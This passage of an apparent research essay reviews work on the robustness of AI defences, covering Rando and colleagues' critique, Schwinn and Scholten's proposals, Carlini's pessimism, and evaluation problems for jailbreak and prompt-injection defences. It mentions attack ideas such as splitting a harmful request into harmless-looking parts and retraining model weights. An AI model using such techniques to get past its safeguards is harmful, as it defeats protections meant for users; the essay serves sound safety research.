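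The problems are also harder to solve. Rando and colleagues say people still find better attacks on text than programs do. Some developers also want models that stay safe after an attacker has retrained them, which means defending the weights as well as the input.

Evaluation may be the worst of the three. If a defence filters outputs with a model similar to the one judging the attacks, it can get a nearly perfect score while both models miss the same harmful answers. Companies also update their products without notice, so nobody can repeat an experiment on the same system.

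Rando and colleagues answer four objections. The first is that research looks harder only because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. They partly accept this but doubt that researchers who could not solve the toy problem will solve the real one. The second is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent, because a model only has to avoid giving certain answers. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. The third is that layers of filters around a model are enough. They agree that filters protect users but say that secrecy about them prevents proper testing. The fourth is that newer models seem harder to attack. Rando and colleagues reply that this may be true of typical attacks but not of the worst ones.

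That last reply is weaker now than when Rando and colleagues first made the argument in early 2025. They describe defences against prompt injection as trained mainly on known attacks, but SecPO searches for new ones and held up well against an adaptive attack on AgentDojo. An attack there succeeds when the agent does something specific that it should not do, so the measurement doesn't depend on anyone's idea of harm. Rando and colleagues themselves say that the attacker's goal in prompt injection is often clear. Their case is stronger for jailbreaks and unlearning, and "any" in the subtitle is too broad.

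In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) independently reach a similar diagnosis and spend more of their paper on remedies. They want researchers to use open models, shared leaderboards and separate tests for different harms. Some benchmarks, for example, count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, but some developers never trained their models to refuse it, so including it in a single robustness score mixes a design choice with a weakness.

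They also point out that an old way of checking tests of defences doesn't work for language models. An attack that can change an image without limit should always succeed, because it can replace the whole picture, so if it fails, the test is faulty. Automated attacks on language models often fail even without a limit, so testers can't use this check to tell whether the defence is good or the attack is weak.

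Their advice could lead researchers to choose problems that are easy to measure but unrealistic. Small perturbations were simple, reproducible and measurable, but critics argued in 2018 that they resembled no real attack. Prompt injection suggests that a problem can be both measurable and realistic, though not every measurable problem will be.

### Which reasons for the research survive

Carlini and colleagues gave three reasons in 2019 for studying these defences: stopping real attackers, testing how badly a system can fail, and measuring how far machines still are from human perception. The second reason applies even without attackers. If a system fails once in a billion random situations, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas someone searching for it might find it quickly.

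By 2022 Carlini had become more selective about which kinds of robustness he still had hope for. His slides *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* list general robustness, worst-case robustness and robustness to practical attacks, with "we still have a chance!" written only beside the last. He compares the field with cryptography, where the AES cipher was "basically perfect" within six years, whereas undergraduates were still breaking published machine-learning defences. The comparison is a little unfair, because cipher designers can choose any function that is hard to break, while a classifier's outputs also have to match human judgement.

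In his later talk, he told alignment researchers that some nine thousand papers had produced very little progress on one small problem, and advised them to choose problems that did not include it. He thought text might be easier to defend than images because it gives an attacker fewer choices. But he could check an image defence in two days, and he knew of nobody who could do the same for a language model.

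Rando and colleagues still see two reasons for this research, to expose real vulnerabilities and to advance scientific understanding, and they want researchers to state in each paper which one they are pursuing. Showing that someone can make a product do harm is useful even if "harm" stays vague. Scientific work needs a problem defined precisely enough to measure progress, and for this purpose they still defend studying small perturbations. Carlini is one of the paper's four authors, so despite his pessimism about worst-case robustness, he evidently does not want the subject abandoned.

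### What would have been learned anyway

Much of this knowledge predates defences against small perturbations. The rule of assuming that an attacker knows the system comes from Kerckhoffs, who wrote about ciphers in 1883. Researchers on spam and malware had described attackers' goals and abilities well before 2014. Attack research alone would have shown that classifiers are fragile, and it also supplied some of the tools. For example, averaging gradients over random changes came from work on making physical objects that fool a classifier from many angles. Companies that sell agents would presumably have hired people to attack those agents anyway.

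Other results needed somebody to propose a defence first. Researchers learned to compute gradients through a rounding step, and to look for a loss that rescaling cannot disable, only because defences had blocked the simpler attacks. Goodfellow wrote in 2018 that broken defences are often still useful because they lead to stronger attacks. RobustBench's comparisons required a large collection of robust networks, and its privacy figures corrected an impression that a few early networks had given. Certificates for a model's inputs are defence work by definition, even though the mathematics began elsewhere. So is the min-max training that researchers have since adapted to poisoning and prompt injection.

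Broken defences can also contain good ideas. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) notes that adversarial training revived an approach that others had tried and wrongly dismissed. It adds that the defence it re-examines seems useful for generating and interpreting images.

Researchers probably learned the most from the early failures. By Carlini's account, the thirteen defences of 2020 contained no deep new lesson, and their developers had even argued at length that they were not making the old mistake. Relearning the same lesson several times takes a lot of effort, and it is hard to see what the later broken defences contributed beyond evidence that testing is difficult.
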